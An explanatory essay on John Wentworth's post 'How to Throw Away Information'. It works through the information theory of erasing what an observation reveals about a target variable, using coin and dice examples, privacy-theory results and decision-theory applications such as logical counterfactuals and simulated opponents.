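# Wentworth's "How to Throw Away Information": erasing what data say about a target while keeping the rest

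## Two coins and two ways to throw information away

"How to Throw Away Information" is a short essay in information theory that John Wentworth posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 September 2019. Wentworth asks how someone who has made an observation can forget everything in it that bears on one chosen question while keeping as much of the rest as possible. For example, a recruiter who has read a CV might want to forget everything that bears on the applicant's age. Removing the date of birth isn't enough, because the recruiter could still estimate the age from the year of graduation and, less accurately, from much of the rest of the CV. Removing all of those details would hide the age, but it would also remove most of the CV.

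Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The AXRP podcast episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction, and in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he still put sorting out "fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction" at the start of his research plan. The 2019 post is about a much smaller problem that doesn't depend on AI. The post just before it, "Probability as Minimal Map", took up the opposite task of keeping only what bears on the question and dropping the rest. Wentworth's opening example uses two coins to show that swapping what is kept and what is discarded in a solution to one task need not give a solution to the other.

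### Counting in bits

We flip two fair coins and write each result as 0 or 1. The observation, X, is the pair of results, so it has four possible values: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A probability distribution lists each possible value with its probability, which here is always 1/4.

*Information Theory*, a set of introductory notes on a Stanford website, uses a guessing game to explain how much someone learns by seeing X. A correct guess earns points equal to one over its probability. Guessing a stranger's birthday earns about 365 points, and guessing only the month earns about 12. December earns slightly less than 12 because it is a long month and so easier to guess. Points multiply when guesses combine, so calling one coin correctly earns 2 points and calling both earns 4. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a quantity that adds instead, which is easier to work with. An event of probability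 p then carries −log₂ p bits, so one coin is worth 1 bit and a pair of coins 2 bits.

The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the average of this quantity over the variable's possible values. For the pair of coins all four values carry 2 bits, so H(X) = 2. The target variable, Y, is the number of 1s, that is, the sum of the two coins. It equals 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4, so its entropy is

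H(Y) = 1/4 · 2 + 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 = 1.5 bits.

Entropy is called an amount of information even though it depends only on the probabilities of messages, not their content. Another introduction, also titled *Information Theory*, traces the idea to mathematicians and engineers of the Second World War, including Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, who worked on coding, code-breaking and automatic control. It defends the name on the grounds that the measure works and that people who tried to build communication channels in defiance of the theorems failed.

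Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that learning one variable tells you about the other. It equals the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. A sum of 0 or 2 determines both coins, but a sum of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves 1 bit of uncertainty between (0,1) and (1,0). On average half a bit remains, so I(X;Y) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. The calculation gives the same number in the other direction, because the sum has 1.5 bits of uncertainty and seeing the coins removes all of it. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are statistically independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other.

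### Keeping the sum, erasing the sum

It is easy to keep only the sum by adding the coins, recording the total, and discarding the coins. The total is a function of the observation, since the same pair of coins always gives the same total. This function merges (0,1) and (1,0), which have the same sum, and keeps all other outcomes distinct. It keeps 1.5 of the 2 bits and loses the half bit that records which coin was the 1 when the two differ.

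Erasing the sum should therefore keep that half bit and lose the other 1.5. Nothing can keep more, because the general limit is H(X) − I(X;Y). But the half bit is hard to write down. It answers the question "which coin came up 1?", which has a proper answer only when exactly one coin did. It is unclear what the record should contain after (0,0), since a blank would reveal that the sum was not 1.

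The obvious alternative, recording only the first coin, keeps a full bit about X, which is too much because it reveals half a bit about the sum. If the first coin is 0, the sum cannot be 2, and if it is 1, the sum cannot be 0. Either way, the three possible sums shrink to two equally likely ones, and the uncertainty about the sum falls from 1.5 bits to 1.

Wentworth's first attempt at the problem ends in a proof that no such record exists. He reasons that any strategy for forgetting must specify a final distribution over the four outcomes for each outcome the observer might have seen. The distributions for (0,0) and (1,1) must be the same, or else one could tell a sum of 0 from a sum of 2. Those for (0,1) and (1,0) must match them too, because a different distribution would show that the sum was 1. All four are therefore the same, so the observer ends with the distribution from before the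 flips and has kept no information.

Only one outcome has a sum of 0, so a fixed rule always produces the same record when the sum is 0. If the record is independent of the sum, the rule must also produce that record whenever the sum is 1 or 2. No other sums are possible, so the record is the same for every outcome.

Yet there is half a bit in X over and above the sum, and it seems odd to have to throw it out. Wentworth finds the culprit in the first line of the reasoning, which quietly assumed that the final distribution is a function of the outcome. Drop that assumption and let the observer flip a further coin in private. Call the record S, and produce it like this:

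- after (0,1), set S = 0;
- after (1,0), set S = 1;
- after (0,0) or (1,1), choose S = 0 or S = 1 at random, with equal chances.

We then discard the original pair and any note of whether the private coin was used, since knowing that it was used would reveal that the sum was not 1. The table gives the probability of each combination of outcome and record.

| Outcome X | Sum Y | Probability with S = 0 | Probability with S = 1 |
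|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Total | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the record S is 0, dividing the S = 0 column by its total of 1/2 gives conditional probabilities of 1/4 for (0,0), 1/2 for (0,1), 1/4 for (1,1) and 0 for (1,0). If S is 1, the same step gives 1/4 for (0,0), 1/2 for (1,0), 1/4 for (1,1) and 0 for (0,1). In both cases the sum is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4, which is also its distribution without the record. The record is therefore independent of the sum, so the erasure is complete.

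The uncertainty about X was initially 2 bits, and each of the two distributions has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the observer has kept I(X;S) = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bit of information about X. Wentworth counts it case by case. When the sum is 1, the record shows which coin was the 1, and the probability of the true outcome doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of one bit. When the sum is 0 or 2, the probability of the true outcome stays at 1/4, so there is no gain. Each case occurs half the time, so the average gain is half a bit.

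We can check this by giving the sum to someone who holds only S. If the sum is 0 or 2, they know both coins at once, and if it is 1, they look at S. Together, S and the sum recover the whole observation (0.5 + 1.5 = 2 bits).

S is a fair bit, with an entropy of 1. Half of that is information about the coins, and the other half is noise from the private coin. S is therefore as long as a record of the first coin would be, and it agrees with the first coin three times out of four. Wentworth interprets S as the value of the first coin if the sum was 1, and as a random number otherwise.

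Whether noise erases the information about the sum depends on which outcomes it affects. Suppose we misreport the first coin a quarter of the time, whatever the outcome. This record also agrees with the first coin three times out of four, but it reads 0 with probability 3/4 after (0,0) and 1/4 after (1,1), so it still carries information about the sum. It keeps about 0.19 bit about the coins and leaks about 0.09 bit about their sum. Wentworth's rule keeps 0.5 bit and leaks none, because it adds noise only to the two outcomes where an accurate report of the first coin would reveal information about the sum.

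A private coin helps with erasing the sum, because we can keep half a bit with it and nothing without it. It doesn't help with keeping only the sum, since it could only add irrelevant information or noise to the record.

### The general problem, and why it is not updating

In general, there is an observation X and a target Y. Y need not be a function of X, as the sum was of the coins. The task is to construct a variable S that is independent of Y and, subject to that, has as much mutual information with X as possible. Wentworth lets S depend on X, on randomness and, in the first statement of the problem, on Y. Letting S depend on Y makes no difference for the coins, because they determine the sum, but it matters a good deal when X leaves Y uncertain.

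After building S, the observer throws X away. Before this step, the observer's beliefs are P[X|X], Wentworth's notation for the distribution that assigns probability 1 to the observed value. Afterwards they are P[X|S], which he also writes as P[X|X,/Y], meaning the distribution of X given X, with Y removed. He chose the slash to recall the quotient of a group in algebra, which treats elements as the same when they differ only in a respect one has chosen to ignore.

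The notation is easy to misread as ordinary conditional probability. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise beliefs on new evidence, removes the outcomes that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the others, so it can never bring an excluded outcome back. An observer who has seen (0,1) assigns probability 0 to (1,1), but forgetting raises that probability to 1/4 and increases the observer's uncertainty about the coins from 0 bits to 1.5.

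P[X|X,/Y] also depends on a random draw, not only on how the coins landed. Two observers who both see (0,0) and both forget the sum may end with different distributions, because one may draw S = 0 and the other S = 1. Two Bayesians who start from the same distribution and see the same evidence, by contrast, must end with the same distribution.

The forgetful observer departs from Bayes only in replacing X with S. Someone who never saw the coins, but knew the rule for producing S and was told only that S = 0, would reach the probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 by ordinary conditioning. The forgetful observer adopts the same beliefs. The final distribution is therefore exactly what the retained record supports, provided the observer has forgotten everything else.

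### More than one best record

For the sum of two coins, the best S is very nearly unique. Any record that keeps the full half bit must leave the sum's probabilities at their prior values and completely separate (0,1) from (1,0), so the observer always ends with one of the two distributions above, whatever their labels.

This no longer holds if Y is only whether the sum of the same two coin flips is odd or even. Parity accounts for 1 of the 2 bits, so an erasure can keep at most 1 bit. Wentworth keeps the first coin and forgets the second. Because the second coin is fair, odd and even sums are still equally likely once the first coin is known, and the first coin gives one full bit about X. Keeping the second coin and forgetting the first would also work.

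The two records have no information in common, because the coins are independent, yet each is a perfect solution. They can't be combined, because both coins together reveal the parity. There are also mixed solutions, in which an observer chooses at random which coin to keep and records the choice along with the result.

Erasing the parity requires no private randomness. The even outcomes, (0,0) and (1,1), are equally likely, as are the odd outcomes, (0,1) and (1,0). A deterministic function can therefore split both pairs so that each half contains one even and one odd outcome. The sum needs the private coin because its values 0 and 2 have only one outcome each, which a deterministic function cannot split.

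Keeping only the parity allows no such choice, because the smallest record that does it is the parity itself or a relabelling of it. Wentworth's earlier "Probability as Minimal Map" proves more generally that, for any single true/false question, the smallest summary of everything in X that bears on the question is unique up to relabelling. So when the target Y is the parity, "what X tells about Y" is uniquely defined but "the rest of X" is not. An observer who erases the parity of two coins still has to choose which coin to remember, and nothing in the problem favours either.

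## When the target can be erased, and at what cost

In both coin examples, the sum and the parity, S keeps the full H(X) − I(X;Y) bits. In many other problems, no S can keep that many. A short derivation shows why H(X) − I(X;Y) is the upper limit and what makes a particular S fall below it.

### Two ways to fall short

Consider how much S tells us about X and Y together, I(S;X,Y). We can split this into information about one variable plus further information about the other, and we can do so in either order:

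I(S;X,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X|Y)

I(S;X,Y) = I(S;X) + I(S;Y|X)

The bar means "given", so I(S;X|Y) is what S adds about X for someone who already has Y. Erasure makes I(S;Y) zero. The other term in the first line, I(S;X|Y), equals H(X|Y) − H(X|S,Y), the drop in uncertainty about X when S joins Y. Since H(X|Y) is H(X) − I(X;Y), equating the two lines gives

I(X;S) = [H(X) − I(X;Y)] − H(X|S,Y) − I(S;Y|X).

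Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so no erasure keeps more information than the bracketed quantity. This limit is the erasure bound, and an erasure falls short of it by exactly H(X|S,Y) + I(S;Y|X).

H(X|S,Y) is the information about X that is still missing when both S and Y are known. I(S;Y|X) is the information S gives about Y to someone who already knows X. It can be positive even when S is independent of Y, just as an encrypted message reveals its text to anyone who has the key. For example, let X and Y be independent fair coin flips, and let S record whether they match. S alone doesn't help in guessing Y, but S and X together determine Y. S alone doesn't help in guessing X either, so it keeps no information about X, although the bound is 1 bit.

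If an observer makes S from X and private randomness, S depends on Y only through X, so nothing can be lost this way. The whole shortfall is then H(X|S,Y), and S reaches the bound exactly when S and Y together determine X.

### A list with the real outcome hidden in it

The LessWrong user cousin_it found a general way to build S, first for the problem of rolling two dice and forgetting their sum. The method starts with a list of random rolls, one for each of the eleven possible sums, and replaces the roll listed for the actual sum with the actual roll. After a roll of (3,5), the list might have (1,1) under 2, (2,1) under 3 and so on, with (3,5) under 8. S is this list, with no record of which entry was real.

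Each entry is a fair draw from the pairs with that entry's sum, whatever the true sum was, so the list carries no information about the true sum. Anyone who later learns the sum can look up the roll. Another commenter pointed out that the eleven entries aren't equally likely to be the actual roll. The entry under 2 has probability 1/36, and the entry under 7 has probability 6/36. An observer who knows how the list was made can calculate these probabilities. A roll of two dice carries 5.17 bits of information and the sum carries 3.27, so the list keeps the remaining 1.90.

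A shorter record also reaches the bound, with only 60 possible values compared with 86,400 for the list. Each sum has between one and six possible rolls, and 60 is divisible by every number from 1 to 6. For each sum, we can therefore divide 60 points equally among the possible rolls and record a random point from the actual roll's share. For two coins, the same method uses two points and gives Wentworth's S.

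In general, the list has one entry for each possible y, drawn from P[X|Y=y], except that the true X goes under the true Y. Information theorists call the underlying fact the functional representation lemma. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) states that for any two variables, there is a third that is independent of the first and, together with the first, determines the second. The list and Y together therefore determine X, so H(X|S,Y) is always zero. The remaining shortfall is I(S;Y|X), which is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y given X. If X determines Y, this is zero and the list reaches the bound. The observer can then compute Y from X and doesn't need to see it separately.

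This case has a practical use in machine learning, where engineers try to remove a concept such as gender from the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or texts. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the same bound for this task, assuming that each representation belongs to only one group, so that X determines the concept. It gives an erasure that reaches the bound when the groups' probabilities are the same up to reordering, but it wrongly claims that no erasure can reach the bound otherwise. The coin sum is a counterexample, because it divides the outcomes into groups of one, two and one, which no reordering can match, yet Wentworth's S keeps the full half bit. The paper's method maps every group onto one shared distribution, and it fell short of the bound in a synthetic test with unequal groups. A fine enough shared distribution, like the 60 points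 for the dice, would have reached it.

### When X leaves Y uncertain

Wentworth claims that cousin_it's list reaches the bound whenever the observer sees both X and Y. A late comment refutes this with two independent coins. X carries no information about Y, so the observer can keep all of X, which is 1 bit. The list has one entry for Y = 0 and one for Y = 1, and each is a fair coin flip. Half the time the entries agree and reveal X. When they differ, X is equally likely to be either value, because the list gives no hint about Y. The list therefore keeps half a bit about X on average. The missing half bit is I(S;Y|X), the information the list gives about Y once X is known.

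The problem is how often each list comes up. Rassouli and Gündüz (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy*, proved that the best S for an observer who sees both variables always has the form of a list, with one value of X for each value of Y. For the independent coins, the best choice uses only the two lists whose entries agree.

Better weights don't always rescue the bound, though. Let X and Y be two different numbers from {1,2,3}, with all six ordered pairs equally likely. Given Y, there are two possible values of X, so the bound is 1 bit. A list must put one of the two other numbers under each value of Y, which allows eight lists:

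- In six of them some number appears twice. An example is 3, 3, 1 under Y = 1, 2, 3. This list makes X = 3 twice as likely as X = 1 and excludes X = 2, which is worth 2/3 of a bit.
- In the other two, each number appears once, so the list says nothing about X.

cousin_it's recipe gives all eight lists the same chance and keeps 1/2 bit on average. Using only the six lists with a repeated number keeps 2/3, and a bound in Rassouli and Gündüz's 2023 paper shows that nothing does better. So even an observer who sees everything has to give up a third of a bit.

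Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026) prove results in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* that give a quick test for some of these failures. An S can reach the bound only if each value of X is equally likely under every value of Y that allows it. Suppose X is the first of two coins and Y is their sum. The first coin has a 1/2 chance of being 1 if the sum is 1, but it must be 1 if the sum is 2. No S can therefore reach the bound of 0.5 bit, and the best S keeps only 0.19 bit. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an S can reach the bound, since the two different numbers pass it and still miss the bound.

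When X and Y share a lot of information, the loss is small by comparison. In *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, Li (2026) proved that an observer who sees both variables can always find an S that loses less than log₂(I + 2) + 1 bits, where I is the mutual information between X and Y. If they share 1,000 bits, the loss is under 11. The guarantee is useless for the first coin and the sum, because it allows a loss of 2.3 bits when there is only half a bit to keep. Some growth with the logarithm of I is unavoidable, because Li and El Gamal had constructed examples in which even the best S loses at least log₂(I + 1) − 1 bits.

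### Seeing only X

Wentworth was mainly interested in an observer who sees X but not Y, like the recruiter who reads the CV without learning the applicant's age. The post left open whether such an observer can always reach the bound, and two comments showed that this is not always possible.

One used the two different numbers. If S reached the bound, S and Y together would determine X, so S would again amount to a list. An observer who sees X = 1 knows only that Y is 2 or 3, and so has to write 1 under both. The most common entry in the list then reveals X, and therefore a value that Y can't have.

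This argument shows only that the bound is out of reach, but the observer can't keep any information about X. Let q be the probability that X = 1 after seeing S. Y is never 1 when X = 1, and is 1 half the time otherwise, so the probability that Y = 1 is (1 − q)/2. Erasing Y requires this to stay at 1/3, so q must be 1/3, as it was before seeing S. The same reasoning applies to X = 2 and X = 3.

cousin_it's counterexample was the first coin and the sum. If S gives the first coin probability q of being 1, the sum is 2 with probability q/2. That has to stay at 1/4, so q has to stay at 1/2. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) contains the general result: when X has only two possible values and is at all correlated with Y, someone who sees only X can keep nothing.

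| Example | Erasure bound | cousin_it's list | Best S from X and Y | Best S from X alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, erase their sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two independent coins, erase the second | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two different numbers from {1,2,3}, erase the second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| First coin, erase the sum of both | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

*All entries are bits of information about X.*

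### Corners and mixtures

Wentworth accepted the counterexamples and asked how much an observer can keep in any given problem without seeing Y, and whether there is a standard way to construct the best S. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) had answered both questions two years earlier in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*. They call the requirement that S be independent of Y "perfect privacy". They also write Y for the data and X for the secret, so the description of their method below swaps the letters back.

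Each value of S leaves the observer with some set of probabilities for X. Call this a belief. The beliefs have to meet two conditions:

- Every belief must imply the original probabilities for Y. Otherwise that value of S would reveal something about Y.
- The beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the original probabilities for X.

The beliefs that meet the first condition form a flat-sided shape, such as a line segment or a polygon, with finitely many corners. The best S uses only corners, because any other belief is a mixture of corners, and replacing it with those corners lowers the average uncertainty about X without revealing anything about Y. To find it, we list the corners, compute the entropy of each, and choose the weights that recover the original probabilities with the lowest average entropy. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that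 computers solve efficiently, although the number of corners can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

For the two coins and their sum, an allowed belief must give (0,0) and (1,1) probability 1/4 each and divide the remaining 1/2 between (0,1) and (1,0). These beliefs form a line segment whose ends give the full 1/2 to (0,1) or to (1,0). These ends are the two final distributions that Wentworth found, and mixing them equally gives back the original probabilities. For the dice, each of cousin_it's lists, with its weights, is likewise a corner of the set of allowed beliefs.

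Rassouli and Gündüz work through a case where X doesn't determine Y. X has four values, a, b, c and d, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The chance that Y is "yes" rather than "no" is 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, or 0.4625 overall. A corner pairs one value of X whose chance of "yes" is below 0.4625 with one whose chance is above it, in the proportion that makes their average 0.4625.

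| Values of X in the belief | Their probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.910 | 0.698 |
| a and c | 0.188, 0.813 | 0.696 | 0.154 |
| b and d | 0.156, 0.844 | 0.625 | 0.148 |
| c and d | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.954 | 0 |

The best S therefore has three values, one for each corner with a positive weight. An observer who sees c always records "a or c", and one who sees d always records "b or d". After a, the record is "a or b" 94% of the time and "a or c" otherwise. After b, it is "a or b" 91% of the time and "b or d" otherwise. This keeps 0.915 of the original 1.75 bits, against an erasure bound of 1.622. (Rassouli and Gündüz print 0.906 and 1.306, which don't follow from their own probabilities.)

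The same geometry shows when an observer can erase the information about Y and still keep some information about X. This requires a way to change the probabilities of X without changing those of Y, which exists exactly when the distributions P[Y|X=x], one for each x, are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others (negative weights allowed). They are always dependent if X has more possible values than Y. There are far more possible CVs than ages, so a recruiter who knew all the probabilities could discard the information about age in a CV and still keep some of the rest.

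Continuous variables can behave differently. Rassouli and Gündüz show that if X and Y are jointly Gaussian (the two-variable version of the bell curve), an observer who sees only X can keep nothing, however weak the correlation. An observer who sees both can subtract the part of X that Y predicts and keep the remainder. With a correlation of 0.5, the remainder carries 1 bit of information about X.

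### Two guesses about the general answer

The comments also contain two guesses about what someone who sees only X can do. cousin_it suggested that if X doesn't determine Y, no S can both erase Y and allow X to be recovered from S and Y together. Wentworth guessed that the best S erases all of X's information about the distribution P[Y|X]. This distribution is the smallest summary of X's information about Y, so erasing it seemed to discard as little as possible.

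One small example refutes both. Let X be low, middle or high with equal probability, and let Y be 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let S record only whether X is the middle value. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X is the middle value, and also when it isn't, because X is then equally likely to be low or high. S is therefore independent of Y.

S has an entropy of 0.918 bit, all of it information about X. This equals the erasure bound, H(X) − I(X;Y) = 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bit. The erasure is reversible because S and Y together determine X. If S excludes the middle, Y = 0 means X is low and Y = 1 means X is high. This holds even though X does not determine Y a third of the time.

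Wentworth's guess keeps nothing of X here, because the three values of X give three different distributions for Y, so P[Y|X] identifies X. The guess is stricter than necessary. For S to be independent of Y, only the average of P[Y|X] has to be the same for every value of S. In the example, S reveals whether P[Y|X] is an even split or makes Y certain, but the two certain cases average to an even split, so learning S doesn't change the probabilities for Y.

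Rassouli and Gündüz had in effect already settled how good the guess is. Erasing P[Y|X] keeps H(X) − H(P[Y|X]) bits, which they call non-private information. They prove that the best S never keeps less than this, and that it keeps the same amount only when the different distributions among the P[Y|X=x] are linearly independent. That condition holds whenever X determines Y, so the guess is right for the coin sum. It fails in the three-value example because the even split is the average of the two certainties. It also fails in their four-value example, where the guess keeps nothing and the linear program keeps 0.915 bit.

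## Forgetting as a tool in decision theory

Wentworth's post ends with two possible uses for erasure in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. An agent might forget what it knows about its own choice so it can consider alternatives. It might also forget to hide its next move from an opponent, and Wentworth hoped this would explain why players in some games should act at random.

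### Making room for another choice

An agent usually chooses by comparing what would happen under each available action. This gets difficult when the agent can work out its own choice in advance. Suppose a program knows its own source code and deduces that it will take action A. To consider what would happen if it took B, it has to suppose that a fixed calculation had a different result, which is a bit like supposing that 7 is even. Decision theorists call this kind of supposition a logical counterfactual, and they had no agreed way to evaluate one when Wentworth wrote.

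Wentworth's post cites Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), whose main example is the transparent Newcomb problem. One box holds $1,000, and a second, transparent box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the transparent box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor that is never wrong puts the million in the transparent box only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it. An agent that sees the million can therefore conclude that it will one-box. No consistent version of the problem has an agent see the million and then two-box, even though two-boxing seems to bring an extra $1,000.

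Leong's solution is to erase the knowledge of which choice the agent makes, along with the observation of the million, which would reveal that choice. Two consistent cases remain. One-boxers find the million and leave with it, while two-boxers find an empty box and leave with $1,000, so one-boxing is better. The predictor still has to predict how a two-boxer would respond to a full box, which no two-boxer can face, so Leong lets the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that describes a full box.

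Deciding how much to erase is harder. Leong adds a second stage, in which one-boxers choose between $1,000 and $2,000 and two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, one-boxing no longer has a definite payoff, because some one-boxers then take $1,000 and others $2,000. If we keep the knowledge that the agent maximizes its money, we may be able to deduce its choice again. Leong therefore compares whole policies, each covering all three decisions. The best policy is to two-box and then take the $10 million.

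One commenter objected that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly reduces the problem. Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics have many free parameters too, but he admitted that he hadn't spent much time on how to decide what to forget.

The same commenter doubted that an agent needs to forget. Suppose a perfect predictor cooks you dinner and serves only meals it predicts you will eat. If it serves pudding, you know that you will eat pudding. But if you dislike pudding, you should be the kind of person who would refuse it, because then the predictor will never serve it. On this view, an agent can usefully consider an action that contradicts what it knows. Leong was mainly trying to help an outside observer judge whether an agent had chosen well, whereas Wentworth wanted the agent itself to forget.

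Leong pointed out the connection three days before "How to Throw Away Information" appeared. On 2 September 2019, he commented under "Probability as Minimal Map" that probabilities and logical counterfactuals both depend on what someone knows. In a deterministic universe described in full detail, an agent could have made only one choice, but a less detailed description leaves several possibilities open. Wentworth replied that this was basically what he planned to cover next. He added that forgetting sometimes requires randomizing one's beliefs, and that the idea might lead to a new derivation of Nash equilibria.

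### What a measure of forgetting adds

Leong's account is informal, but Wentworth's formalism would let us count the bits an agent has to forget. In the transparent Newcomb problem, suppose an observer initially thinks Leong's two cases are equally likely. Telling them apart takes 1 bit, and the agent's choice accounts for all of it, so the erasure bound is 1 − 1 = 0. The observer can't keep any information about the box, which agrees with Leong's point that the agent has to forget seeing the million.

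But this calculation depends on the starting probabilities. If the observer could deduce from the start that the agent would one-box, the choice has zero entropy, so there is no information about it to erase, and two-boxing still has probability zero afterwards. Erasure can bring back an alternative only if the starting distribution gave it a nonzero probability. This isn't a problem for coins, but an agent that can deduce its own choice needs a distribution from before it made the deduction, and Wentworth's post doesn't provide one.

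The formalism also doesn't say which Y to erase, or why. Even a fixed Y can leave several counterfactuals open, as Nisan's *Counterfactuals thick and thin* (2018) illustrates. You guess heads, and a fair coin lands tails. How would it have landed if you had guessed tails? One way to answer is to erase your guess, keep a record of the rest, and then put in the other guess:

- If the record is how the coin landed, it would still have landed tails.
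- If the record is whether your guess was right, it would still have been wrong, so the coin would have landed heads.

If both guesses were equally likely beforehand, each record is independent of the guess and keeps 1 bit, which is the erasure bound. Nisan calls either choice a "thin" counterfactual. We reject the second answer because we know that guesses don't affect coins. This is causal knowledge, which bits don't measure. Nisan adds that nobody had an equivalent for logical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the result of a calculation one hasn't done.

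Leong soon had doubts himself, writing in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (November 2019) that thinking about counterfactuals as erasure can be "incredibly misleading". He now weakened the assumption that the agent sees a full box instead of removing it, so that the agent either sees a full box or is only simulated as seeing one. A two-boxer can meet this condition, because the predictor can simulate it in front of a full box and then leave the real box empty. Leong concluded that the question is which assumption to erase or relax, and that social convention decides what still counts as the same problem. In Wentworth's terms, relaxing an assumption adds possible outcomes. This has to happen before any erasure, because erasure can only redistribute probability among outcomes already listed.

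Leong's later essay *The Nature of Counterfactuals* gives a reason to doubt that we could settle the choice of Y by results, picking the Y whose erasure leads agents to do well. He asks why agents shouldn't use absurd counterfactuals, such as expecting the world to explode if he publishes a post. The natural answer, that such agents would do worse, requires comparing agents across possible worlds, so we must already have decided which worlds are possible. An agent that starts with one set of worlds will generally conclude that agents using the same set decide best. Leong thinks we can live with this circularity, though he admitted that he was struggling to get from it to a concrete theory.

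### Uncertainty and strategy

People use probabilities to describe what they don't know, such as the result of a coin flip they haven't seen. They also use probabilities to choose their own actions, as when a goalkeeper dives to a random side so that the striker can't predict it. Wentworth wanted one account of both uses. He had raised the idea in August 2019 in the comments on his post *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

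One example in the post combines the two uses of probability. A traffic map recommends a quiet road, all its users take it, and the road fills up. The prediction is wrong because people believed it. Wentworth suggests that the mapmakers could do better by randomizing between several routes.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote the series on embedded agency that Wentworth was responding to, thought two uses of probability might be "fundamentally different". One describes uncertainty about a fact. The other arises when a fact depends on the agent's own belief in a way that would make any definite prediction wrong, so the agent has to treat the fact as random. Wentworth was more confident that a single interpretation of probability would cover both, and he thought throwing away information was the key. He cited as evidence the problem of forgetting the sum of two dice, where the best solution randomizes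 the observer's own beliefs. Demski replied that he didn't yet see why randomizing helped, and Wentworth promised to write a post about it.

Demski and Wentworth also disagreed about what to explain. Demski didn't expect standard game theory to survive, because it describes equilibria without explaining how a reasoner finds one. He wanted a theory of learning over time. Wentworth thought it would be far easier to understand a single decision first. So even a successful derivation of Nash equilibria would have left out much of what Demski wanted.

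The coin example gives Wentworth some support. The observer uses a private coin to hide the sum from their later self, much as a player hides a move from an opponent, and the result is still an ordinary probability distribution. However, the amount of noise depends only on how likely each outcome is, while a player also has to consider what each outcome is worth.

### An opponent who runs a copy

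Wentworth's post describes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The opponent runs a copy of the agent's source code, sees what the copy does, and plays whatever beats it. If the agent's program is deterministic, the copy makes the same move as the agent, so the opponent can always choose the best reply.

Wentworth suggests that the agent throw away any information its own move gives about the copy's. The opponent could then learn nothing about the agent's move from the copy's. He hoped one could re-derive Nash equilibria this way, with forgetting as the only source of randomness. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. The strategies can be mixed, meaning a player chooses among moves with fixed probabilities.

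An opponent's advantage depends on whether it can predict an agent's random numbers as well as its strategy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent who learns only these probabilities gains nothing, while one who can also predict the robot's random numbers wins every time. Wentworth's proposal requires the agent and its copy to draw their random numbers separately, so that the opponent sees one sample from the agent's mixed strategy but not the agent's actual move.

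Wentworth gave no numerical example, so the one below is new. Its payoffs are lopsided so that the equilibrium isn't automatically a 50/50 mixture. Each number is the agent's payoff, and the opponent receives its negative.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Top | −1 | 2 |
| Agent plays Bottom | 1 | −1 |

Let p be the probability that the agent plays Top. Its average payoff is 1 − 2p if the opponent plays Left and 3p − 1 if the opponent plays Right. Both equal 0.2 at p = 2/5. The agent's Nash strategy is p = 2/5, because at any other p, an opponent who knows p can hold the agent's average payoff below 0.2.

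The copying opponent doesn't respond to p directly. It plays Left if the copy plays Top, which happens with probability p, and Right otherwise. The agent's average payoff is therefore

p(1 − 2p) + (1 − p)(3p − 1) = 5p − 5p² − 1.

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 0.25.

| Probability of Top | Payoff against the copier | Payoff against an opponent who knows the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
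| 2/5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

The two moves are independent for every value of p, so independence alone doesn't select the Nash strategy. It doesn't even rule out always playing Top, since a constant is statistically independent of everything. Erasure can't help choose p either. Before the agent forgets anything, its move and the copy's are identical, so removing all information about one from the other leaves nothing. S is then pure noise, and the definition of erasure doesn't specify how often that noise should be Top.

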